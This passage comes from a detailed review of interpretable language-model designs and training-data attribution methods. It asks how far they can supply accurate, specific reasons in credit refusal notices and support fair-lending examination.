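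It would be risky for a lender to use this to suppress a forbidden factor such as illness, because information about illness could still reach the answer through a leaking concept or the residual. Guide Labs' suppression tool is also unsuitable for testing a reason. When it edits the logits, it lowers only the tokens that the concept promotes, because plain subtraction of a concept made the model favour unrelated words. If "high debt" raises "refuse" by 0.5 and lowers "approve" by 0.4, it contributes 0.9 to the gap between them, but this edit would remove only 0.5.

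The most direct outside test comes from medicine. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 descriptions of patients or messages from them, of which 144 involved a hazard that needed action. They then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and checked whether the model's answers improved. On the 132 hazards in cases that a doctor had written, the results were:

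| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Chosen at random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. A lender should run the same comparison. If removing "high debt" changes decisions no more often than removing a random concept, the lender has little basis for citing high debt as a reason.

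The study is weaker evidence against the design than it appears. Steerling-8B was nearly useless at the task from the start. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so there was little good judgement for the concepts to control. The study also classified free-text answers by searching for keywords. The concept module's exact arithmetic applies to one token at a time, so a change may fail to have its intended effect at many points in an answer of up to 300 tokens. A lender could avoid this problem by requiring a one-word decision.

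Basu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the fact that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01, and infer that the concepts contribute very little. But the finished model is designed to use only 32 of its 33,732 named concepts for each token, which leaves about 99.9% of them inactive, and the few active ones could still matter a great deal. Basu and colleagues also describe the concept library as medical, but only about 8% of it is.

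### From the application to the concepts

The decomposition begins after the last of the 32 layers. Even if every name is right and the residual is tiny, it shows only that "unstable work" added 0.2 to the score, not how the model got from the applicant's note to an activation of 0.25. All the difficulties of tracing an ordinary language model apply to those layers.

Ismail and colleagues offer a partial answer by using integrated gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to a concept's activation. The method moves gradually from a masked token to the real one, measures how sensitive the activation is at each step, and averages the results. Combining these estimates with the concept contributions gives a chain such as "gap from March to June" → "unstable work" → "refuse".

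The method has the same weakness as SHAP when factors interact. The simplified neuron from earlier responds only to the debt and note signals together, so removing either takes away the full 0.2, but the method assigns 0.1 to each. Its intermediate steps also use blends of a mask and a word, which the model never saw in training, although it saw masks and words separately. Masking the phrase completely and running the model again is a more direct check.

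### How far this meets the five requirements

Most of the evidence for Steerling-8B comes from its developer, Guide Labs. The company's *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems* promotes a commercial platform called Clarity, introduced in June 2026, and lists the company's investors. Guide Labs is unusually open about failed experiments in its papers, and anyone can download the model and check the arithmetic. But neither the company's published tests nor Basu and colleagues' study involved a credit decision. Guide Labs has said that it wants loan officers to be able to verify whether a language model is relying unfairly on protected characteristics such as race, but it has not shown that they can.

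The reasons can be specific if the library contains the right concepts, but a general library may contain "personal finance" and not "debt payments too high for income", which is the level of detail a notice needs. A lender might have to add credit concepts through further training, which Madsen and colleagues expect to give weaker guarantees than including them from the start.

The numbers correctly describe the last step of the calculation, which an ordinary language model's own account is not guaranteed to do. It is still unknown whether the names are accurate for loan applications. The clearest shortfall is incompleteness, because a large residual may contain a principal reason that nobody can state.

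Applicants could understand "high debt" or "missed payments" and dispute the facts behind them, but they couldn't tell from "unstable work" which sentence had counted against them. An examiner could check more than with an ordinary language model, because the application, the model version and the settings would be enough to recalculate every contribution and see how large the residual was. Before sending each notice, the lender could also rerun the model without the reasons it plans to give, and refer the case to an analyst if the model still refuses the application. The example applicant's file would go to the analyst.

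## Other transparent designs: prototypes, sparse weights and separate modules

Steerling-8B makes only the last step of its calculation readable. Other designs make different parts of a language model readable, such as how information moves between words or the connections between neurons. Their developers have tested them on children's stories, web text and computer code, but not on credit decisions. A refusal notice has to name facts about the applicant, whereas a prototype, a circuit or a module is part of the model, so a lender using any of these designs needs a reliable way to link that part to facts about the applicant.

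### Five ways to build transparency in

The survey by Gao and colleagues, presented in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, sorts transparent designs by what the developer does to the network:

| Principle | What the developer does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Builds the model from operations whose mathematics people can follow | Additive models | Less expressive, less efficient to train |
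| Concept alignment | Ties internal numbers to human concepts | Concept bottlenecks | May represent less, or need labelled data |
| Representational decomposability | Splits the hidden state into parts that people can change separately | Backpack models | Hard to achieve without much supervision or a loss of flexibility |
| Explicit modularization | Divides the network into modules, with a router that picks some of them for each input | Mixtures of experts | Routing complicates training |
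| Latent sparsity induction | Trains the network to use few connections or few neurons | Weight-sparse models | Harder training, possible loss of ability |

In this scheme, a design is transparent by construction only if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one directly changes the output. The categories overlap. For example, a Backpack model gives every word a fixed set of vectors for its different senses and predicts from a weighted sum of these vectors. Anyone can see how much each word contributed to the prediction, but an ordinary neural network calculates the weights.

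The survey covers work up to late 2025, so it omits two newer prototype-based designs. PRISM fits best under decomposability because it splits the final hidden state into parts. The Prototype Transformer is closer to modularization because it sends information through separate channels.

Gao and colleagues warn that researchers mostly judge such designs by indirect measures of interpretability, such as how few connections a network uses. A network can have very few connections and still contain neurons that each have several unrelated meanings.

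### Deciding by resemblance to past cases

A prototype is a typical case with which a model compares new input. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021) describes a simple version called Proto-Trex, which classifies texts. A language model turns the text into numbers, and the system measures how similar they are to those of a few representative texts from the training set. It then multiplies each similarity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For the example applicant, an invented calculation might look like this:

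| Past application | Outcome | Similarity | Weight | Contribution to "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defaulted | 0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | Defaulted | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| C | Repaid | 0.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Total | | | | +1.2 |

The sum is as easy to follow as a scorecard's, but the similarities come from an ordinary language model, and the table does not show whether the applicant resembles A because of heavy debts, late payments or an apologetic note. The reason "your application resembled one that ended in default" gives the applicant nothing to correct and is no more specific than "your profile matched a higher-risk segment". Showing application A to the applicant could also reveal another borrower's personal data.

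An examiner with lawful access to the old files could learn more from the comparison. If the applicant's closest matches had low debts but all wrote in a second language, the examiner would have good reason to test whether language was affecting decisions.

### PRISM

In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), Ley, Nguyen and colleagues at Harvard and Guide Labs extended the idea to models that generate text. Their design, PRISM, keeps the ordinary layers and changes only the output step.

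The largest version has 1.6 billion weights and 16,384 prototypes, each a list of 1,600 numbers like the hidden state itself. For each new token, PRISM finds the 32 prototypes most similar to the final hidden state z and splits z into

z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₃₂p₃₂ + leftover

Each p is a prototype, and each a is that prototype's similarity to z, from 0 to 1. As in Steerling-8B, the logit of "refuse" then splits into the same parts.

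Nobody labels the training text, so the parts get their meaning differently. One training penalty pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state from the training text, and another pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype. Each prototype therefore ends up at the centre of a cluster of passages rather than copying any one of them. People can read the passages in the cluster and the tokens the prototype favours. For example, one prototype responds to phrases ending in "a sense of" and favours "purpose" and "belonging".

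In a smaller model trained on children's stories, one test used a sentence about a birthday cake. The prototype that contributed most favoured words such as "tiger", "gorilla" and "dancer" without clustering, but "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it. Clustering raised the model's loss only from 1.244 to 1.251.

At 1.6 billion weights, PRISM trains at 97% of the speed of an ordinary model and has 1.7% more weights. How much ability it loses depends on the training text. When trained on one collection of web pages, it matched an ordinary model of the same size, averaging 48.95 on seven standard tests against 48.89. When trained on another, it scored 47.3 against 49.7 and caught up only after training on five times as much text.

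There is good evidence that the prototypes affect what the model writes. Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content while the model generated text. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, the average rating for such content from a language model judge fell from 0.67 to 0.15 out of 2, while the rating for writing quality barely changed. Removing the leftover from the model trained on stories roughly halved the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token, although removing the prototypes did far more damage.

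PRISM can also score how much a training passage influenced an output. Each passage activates only a few prototypes, so the researchers can store a short record of each one in advance. In a model with 124 million weights, scoring passages this way was about 470 times faster than a standard method, and the two methods' rankings overlapped substantially.

PRISM's main weakness in explaining a refusal is that it groups passages by what is likely to come next. When the model is about to write "refuse", its most active prototypes may represent texts in which some kind of rejection follows, regardless of who was rejected or why. A lender could train the model on its own past files, but it would have to check whether the clusters then formed around debts and late payments or around similar wording. Prototypes at the output also don't show what activated them earlier in the network, as Ley and colleagues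 acknowledge.

The lender therefore cannot copy a prototype's name into a notice. It would have to find which fact in the file activated the prototype, change that fact and run the model again. An examiner could start with the prototype instead. If the passages behind an active prototype mostly mention childcare, and suppressing that prototype turns refusals into approvals, the examiner has a specific suspicion to investigate.

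### Channels in place of attention

Attention, the step that passes information between words, is hard to trace. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it altogether in the transformer, the standard layered design that most language models use. Each layer of the model has 32 channels, each with its own prototype.

A token first "writes" to the channels, dividing its information among them according to how closely it resembles their prototypes. Each channel keeps a running average of what earlier tokens wrote, with older contributions fading. A later token then "reads" mostly from the channels whose prototypes it matches. A contribution from d tokens back counts β^d as much as a fresh one, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the channel learns in training. Its half-life in tokens is

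half-life = −ln 2 / ln β

A contribution halves about every 7 tokens when β = 0.90 and about every 69 when β = 0.99. If the applicant's note came early in a long file, a channel with β = 0.90 would have lost nearly all of it by the end. People can therefore see which channels carried a word and roughly how long it lasted in them.

Many channels specialise in recognisable topics, such as dates, illnesses or stories about school. One responded to references to women. When the researchers disabled it, the probability of the word "women" in suitable sentences fell by 3.1% on average and by as much as 16.6%. Disabling an unrelated channel had a negligible effect. Disabling a channel that partly represented men raised the probability of "women", so the channels evidently interact.

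A fair-lending examiner would want to try the same thing on loan files. If disabling the channel changed some decisions, that would suggest that information about sex was influencing them, but a lack of change would not rule this out, because the same information could travel through other channels. The channels also mix unrelated themes. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, found an average of 3.9 per prototype, compared with 5.0 per attention unit in an ordinary model. Yordanov and colleagues advise treating the labels as approximations.

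Their largest model is small, with 12 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among, was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an ordinary model of the same depth and width. After further training on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, it averaged 67.6 and the ordinary model 71.6, although a language model used as a judge rated their model's free-form writing better.

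Long documents are a particular problem. In smaller versions, doubling the text that the model could use from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised its perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while an ordinary model's fell slightly. Yordanov and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the channels and expect the problem to be smaller in larger models. The design is faster than the ordinary model on texts longer than about 32,000 tokens.

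Even a perfectly labelled channel would not give the lender a principal reason. It might show that information about the gap from March to June reached the end of the file through an employment channel, but not whether the gap counted for or against the applicant. Much of the calculation happens in the rest of each layer, which is the same as in an ordinary model.

### Networks with few connections

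OpenAI researchers took a more drastic approach and removed nearly all the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. (This Gao is not the one cited for the survey.) After every training step, the program set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the aim was for each neuron to have a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

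The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do each of 20 simple tasks. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. The model can still do the task with only this circuit, but fails if the circuit is deleted.

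Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Successful predictions like this are strong evidence that an explanation is right, and lenders could use them too. Suppose a circuit averaged a signal for late payments over the length of the file. An applicant who wrote a longer note would seem to have a better payment record. An examiner who knew the circuit could predict this flaw and confirm it by adding harmless sentences to a few notes.

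Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the leading ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the same limits. Gao and colleagues also spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models remain unexplained.

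In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how much of such a model people can describe. They removed one weight at a time, noted where the predictions changed and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested each rule on new text. The rules held for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's model and about 10% in another sparse model, but for at most 1.5% in two ordinary ones. Sparsity clearly helps, though most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that works.

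There is also a problem with how researchers find the circuits. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced OpenAI's main results and then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which sentences about men had to continue with "is" and sentences about women with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. In another test, many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people in a sentence had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time. Some parts also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

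Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, not sparse training. Most of these tests set the parts outside the circuit to zero instead of to their averages, which Drori thinks may have made the problem worse. This is a danger for lenders, because a search that can find a tidy circuit for a nonsense rule could also find one for whatever lending policy a lender hopes its model follows.

A related design limits how many neurons are active without restricting the connections between them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. An ordinary model predicted the stories equally well with an eighth as many neurons. For a sentence in which hungry Jack looks for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability the model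 gave to "eat". The median across 15 other examples was 12 neurons.

When the researchers removed only those 11 neurons, "eat" still had a fifth of its original probability. A circuit can therefore be enough to produce an answer without being its whole cause. When a model refuses credit, the rest of the model outside the circuit might contain another principal reason, as Steerling-8B's residual might.

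Despite these problems, a circuit comes closer to a usable reason than a prototype or a channel does, although the lender would have to translate it into terms the applicant understands. Suppose part of the circuit became active only when debt payments exceeded 35% of income. If that part was active for the example applicant, and switching it off in the full model turned the refusal into an approval, the lender could write "excessive obligations in relation to income" in the notice and keep the circuit on file as evidence that the reason is accurate.

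The lender could also avoid Drori's objection by letting the extracted circuit make the decisions. The circuit would then be the model, so it would not need to match the network it came from. It would still have to predict defaults well, and with a circuit that small, the lender should check whether a scorecard using the same facts predicts them just as well.

### Modules with assigned roles

Many large language models already consist partly of modules. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts, and adds up their outputs:

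output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

Here x is the token's hidden state, each E is an expert, and each g is the weight the router gives that expert, which is zero for most experts. Anyone running the model can list the experts that handled a token. The list usually means little, because developers use this design to save computation and train the router to spread the work evenly. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the parts inside the experts still respond to several unrelated things.

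MONET, one of the designs in the survey by Gao and colleagues, is meant to give experts readable roles by using hundreds of thousands of very small ones, so that each can in principle specialise in a single feature. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so MONET assembles them from a much smaller set of parts. Two lists of 500 parts each, for example, give 250,000 possible pairs. A person can then see which experts were active and study the texts that activate them, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, except that MONET's experts do the model's own calculation.

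Having so many experts makes the router harder to train, since it may overload some and hardly use others. The survey also counts MONET among designs researchers have evaluated only at small or moderate scale. Developers can instead fix the experts' roles in advance. Apollo-MoE, for example, organises its experts by language family.

If a lender's model had an expert for income, the statement "this module handled income" would be true of almost every application, including the approved ones. The router's weight shows how much the model used the expert, but not whether the expert's output helped or hurt the applicant. An examiner could switch the expert off to see whether the decision depends on it, but this would test a model that can't process income properly, not how the intact model would treat an applicant who earned more.

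A lender that wants modules with clear roles can get them more easily outside the network, using a language model to extract facts from the documents and a scorecard to combine them.

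## Open training and tracing outputs to training data

The designs described so far make parts of a finished model readable. But a model's weights come from its training text, and if that text includes years of biased loan decisions, even a readable model may repeat the bias. Some developers therefore publish the training process as well as the model, and some offer tools that link an output to particular training documents. These measures can help an examiner a great deal but do very little for a refused applicant.

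### What open training discloses

Most models that people call open are only "open weights", as The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* points out, because the developers keep the data and the training process private. A fully open developer would publish much more:

| Disclosure | What an examiner could find out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether it includes old loan decisions |
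| Filtering rules | Whether a filter removed most text by some group of people |
| Code and settings | Whether someone else can repeat the training |
| Intermediate versions | At which stage a behaviour appeared |
| Human feedback | Whether raters preferred answers that turned down borderline applicants |
| Later changes | Whether the model that refused someone in March is still running in June |

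The stages of training differ enormously in size. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, trained its open model OLMo 2 32B on about 4,575 billion tokens of general text in the first stage, 34 billion tokens in a middle stage and 1.6 billion in the final stage, which is less than 0.04% of the total. The final stage teaches the model how to respond to requests, and its data includes example answers and pairs of answers with the better one marked. A developer that published everything except the final-stage data would leave out much of what shapes the model's answer when it is asked to approve or refuse credit.

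A lender may also train the model further on its own past decisions. Those records matter most to a fair-lending examiner, and only the lender can provide them.

### Fully open models in late 2026

Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced models of 7 and 32 billion weights, which Ai2 updated to version 3.1 that December. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by a member of the team, the models come with the full training data, code, intermediate versions, training logs and a detailed technical report. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) added five smaller models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. These are base models, which have not been through the final stage of training, so they are more useful for studying how models learn than for reading loan applications.

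The main European example is Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Its developers trained it only on openly available data and tried to respect the rights of content owners, according to the paper *Apertus*. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* reports that the developers trained the earlier models on another 4 trillion tokens for the version with 8 billion weights and another 2 trillion for the one with 70 billion. At release, they had yet to publish the technical report and intermediate versions. An examiner should therefore check what a developer has published for the exact version a lender uses.

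Open training does not guarantee good performance. In September, Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reported that Apertus had passed four million downloads but struggled to compete with its rivals because of weaknesses on key tasks. Smaller budgets or stricter data rules may be the cause, but a lender that wants a complete training record will probably have to accept a weaker model.

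Published training data can also be too large for anyone to read in full. Olmo 3's main dataset has six trillion tokens, which would take one person more than 30,000 years to read without a break.

### What the leading developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of developers. It checks 100 kinds of information, and its new indicators include some on how companies acquire data. The index covers 13 companies, and falling scores are among its main findings (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score was 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last, according to a news summary (aicatnews, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

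The average in the 2024 edition was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Companies scored lowest that year on the resources they used to build their models, including data.

The index is also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists reports on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, and the index team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's.

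Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The rule also covers free open-source models. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the internet domains that supplied the most. According to the act's preamble, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed and should take trade secrets into account. An examiner might learn from the summary that a model was trained on a personal finance forum, but not which posts were used or whether they discussed particular groups of borrowers.

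### Three ways to trace an output

Suppose a language model has refused the example applicant, and an examiner wants to know which training documents had something to do with it. Current tools answer three different questions:

| Method | Question it answers | Does it claim to show a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text matching | Where do these words appear in the training data? | No |
| Influence functions | How would the output change if the model had trained without this document? | Yes, as an estimate |
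| Similarity search | Which training passages resemble this output? | No |

### Exact text matching

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an OLMo model for word sequences that appear in the model's answer. The tool is fast because its developers sorted the training text in advance. They treated every position in the text as the start of an entry and put the entries in alphabetical order, so software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

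The tool first finds the longest sequences in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It then estimates how unusual each one is by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens:

p(sequence) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × …

Long sequences of rare words get the lowest scores. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring sequences, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each sequence and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, the search averaged about 4.5 seconds.

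Liu and colleagues state that people should not read the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for its claims. For example, if the model writes "excessive obligations in relation to income" in a refusal letter, the tool may find many pages that reproduce the CFPB's sample form. These pages show where the phrase is common, but the model could have used it whether debt or the note led to the refusal.

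A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed items in computer code before tracing it. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each new name broke up a sequence that would otherwise have matched. A search could miss loan records in the same way if the model wrote "missed instalment" where the records had "late payment".

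### Influence functions

The most direct way to find out whether a document affected an output is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the outputs. For a large language model, this would mean a complete training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

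The method calculates a gradient for the answer and one for each training document. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how a tiny increase in that weight would change the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

The g's are the gradients, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Removing one document barely changes a weight if moving that weight would sharply raise the loss on the other documents.

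An invented model has two weights. The gradient for "refuse" is (2, 1), and the gradients for two training documents are (1, 1) for A and (1, −2) for B. Without H, the scores are 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for A and 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 for B, so B seems irrelevant. If the training data constrains the first weight four times as strongly as the second, including H divides the first product by 4. A then scores 1.5 and B scores −1.5. B's negative score means that training on it made "refuse" less likely.

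For a model with seven billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. Researchers therefore use approximations, the crudest of which leaves H out. The formula also assumes that training has fully converged on the best weights, which rarely happens.

Even a perfect calculation of how removing each training example would change a model's output can miss a harmful pattern in lending data. If 5,000 old loan files together led a model to rate applicants from one district as riskier, removing any single file would change almost nothing, so each file would get a low score even though the group caused the harm.

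### The newest tests of influence functions

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the model learned from the documents with the highest scores. They trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without any of the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences were very likely the source. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

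The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the right pattern. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the best result was 35%. When one method was used on a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". An examiner would face the same ambiguity if a high-scoring document mentioned the applicant's district but not lending. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong results could lead to "unwarranted blame". Their models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

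In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a setting closer to that of a lender that trains an existing model on its own files. They taught a model with four billion weights invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. One well-known method, TRAK, found about 90% of the true sources when each fact had one document but less than 10% when it had 50. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. The success rate of a more elaborate method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45% as the number of documents per fact rose to 50.

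They traced much of the problem to the standard way of scoring text. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, but the methods average over all of them. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently:

usual gradient = (1 − p) × corrected gradient

If the model gives the right token a probability of 99%, that token's gradient is a hundredth of the corrected gradient, even if the token contains the fact. Yu and colleagues used the corrected gradient and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of true sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

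They also tested the corrected gradient by retraining on a separate set of real facts. When they removed the documents that the original TRAK ranked highest, the model's accuracy on those facts fell by 8%. With the correction, it fell by 40%, so the corrected ranking was much better at finding the documents that affected accuracy.

This is progress, and it suits a lender that asks the model for a one-word decision, because the tests used single-token answers. But each test answer depended on one invented fact, while a loan decision combines many facts and habits. Yu and colleagues advise caution in real-world use. Keyword search also did very well in their main tests, where the invented facts had distinctive names. An examiner looking for loan records should probably start with keywords, then use influence scores to look for what the keywords missed.

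### Similarity search in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B comes with a search over about 11 billion passages of its training data. Guide Labs stored each passage as a list of 1,024 numbers, compressed the lists and put them in an 808-gigabyte index. To trace a piece of output, the software averages the model's hidden states over that piece, and a small extra network converts the average into a list of 1,024 numbers. The search then returns the passages whose lists are closest to this one in direction.

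The query starts from Steerling-8B's own hidden states, but the stored lists come from a different model, which labelled the training text with concepts. The result therefore depends on how well the extra network translates between the two. When Guide Labs searched for 1,000 passages already in the index, the correct one was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This test shows that the search works despite the compression, but it does not measure how good the translation is or whether the passages influenced anything.

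Madsen and colleagues call the method a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account", because it doesn't estimate what would happen without a given passage. Guide Labs' release announcement in February made a stronger claim, promising to trace outputs to the training data that "drove" them. The later description is more careful and more reliable. PRISM's prototypes are more closely linked to the output because they take part in the model's calculation.

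For the example applicant, a similarity search might return articles about debt and advice on explaining gaps in employment. These results would show that the output resembles such texts, which a reader could already guess from the output.

### What an examiner can do with the training data

An examiner can find tainted data without tracing any single refusal back to it. Suppose a lender trained an open model on 50,000 past decisions, and its loan officers had once turned down many qualified applicants from one district. With access to the records, the examiner could compare approval rates for applicants with similar finances inside and outside the district. The lender could then repeat its own stage of training without the suspect records, and the examiner could run both versions on the same test applications. If the approval gap is smaller in the retrained version, the records were probably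 part of the cause. Repeating the training with different random settings would help rule out chance.

Comparing intermediate versions of the model is an easier check. If the model treats both groups alike before the lender's training and differently afterwards, the examiner should look at the lender's data first. If the gap was already there, the cause probably lies in the developer's data, and the lender would need the developer's help or a different model.

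A model may still learn a pattern after the obvious examples of it are removed from its training data. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that directly supported facts in Wikipedia, the share of those facts that the model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model had apparently learned many of the facts it still got right from indirect clues, although it could have guessed some of them. A lender that deletes biased decisions from its training data should therefore still test the new model for bias.

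A second examiner with the data, code, settings and exact model version could repeat all of this and see whether the results hold. Open training therefore helps most with the requirement that a supervisor be able to check the reasons, though it does not supply them.

### Why the applicant learns little

In a refusal notice, a lender has to name factors in the application, such as debt payments at 40% of income. Tracing the model's output to its training data might instead turn up ten old loan files and a web page about budgeting. These are not factors in the application, and the applicant cannot correct or change them before applying again.

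Even if a perfect influence score showed that 200 old refusals had led the model to count gaps in income against applicants, the lender would still have to establish that the gap counted against this applicant. If it did, the notice should name the gap and can leave out the 200 old refusals.

An applicant could have a stronger interest in the training data if it included their own earlier application. If the lender had recorded their income wrongly, the applicant would want to correct the record. In the EU, the right of access to personal data could help with this, whether or not the record influenced the new decision.

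### Privacy, copyright and trade secrets

Lenders often cannot publish the records that examiners most want to see. Past loan files contain people's incomes, debts and sometimes illnesses, and removing the names may not hide someone's identity if a note describes unusual circumstances. Tracing tools add to the risk by making such details easier to find. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could expose personal information and copyrighted text in the training data.

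Organisations can sometimes build a model together without pooling their records. In July 2026, Ai2 described a Danish project that uses Ai2's FlexOlmo design to combine expertise in a modular model while keeping sensitive data separate. Banks might do the same with loan files, but an examiner would then have to inspect the records at each bank.

Copyright gives developers another reason to disclose little about their training data, since a full list of documents could help authors and publishers sue them. Developers can train only on openly available data, as with Apertus, but such text may still be under copyright. Developers may also treat their choice of data and filters as trade secrets.

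Confidential access can resolve some of these conflicts. A developer could let a supervisor search its training data without publishing it, much as the EU Court of Justice lets an authority or court examine trade secrets and decide what an applicant may see. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour such private disclosure, but argues that it cannot replace public information. For example, a small lender choosing between two models could not see what the developers had told a regulator in confidence about their training data.

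## How to test whether the stated reasons are true and useful

A lender or examiner with access to a model can test the reasons in its refusal notices by changing applications and running them again. The tests work on scorecards, tree-based models and language models, though they are hardest to apply to free text such as the example applicant's note. The order of the tests matters because later results mean little if the model has changed since the refusal or gives different answers to the same file.

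### Fix the model, the prompt and the data

The lender first saves the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings for choosing tokens, the data as the model received it and any reference group used to rank the reasons. It then reruns every refused application unchanged. If a refusal turns into an approval, the lender cannot tell how later edits to that application affect the decision.

An online model may give different answers to the same text even if it always takes the most likely token. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models decide what banks should do about customers' complaints. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received identical texts on different days with its randomness setting at zero, and its decisions matched in 97.2% of cases. At that rate, five or six of 200 decisions would change even if no one edited the texts.

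### Change each stated reason

Suppose the example applicant's notice cites debt and late payments. The lender runs FinRegLab's replacement test three times, substituting a good applicant's data first for the debt figures, then for the late payments, then for both. It should decide beforehand what results would support the stated reasons. For example, it might require each substitution to lower the predicted risk by at least one percentage point, and the combined one to lower it by more than substituting any two factors the notice left out.

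Researchers have several tests of this kind, and the tests can contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* compares three. Let s(x) be how strongly the model favours refusal for application x:

- prediction test: the average of (claimed change in s − actual change in s)², changing one factor at a time
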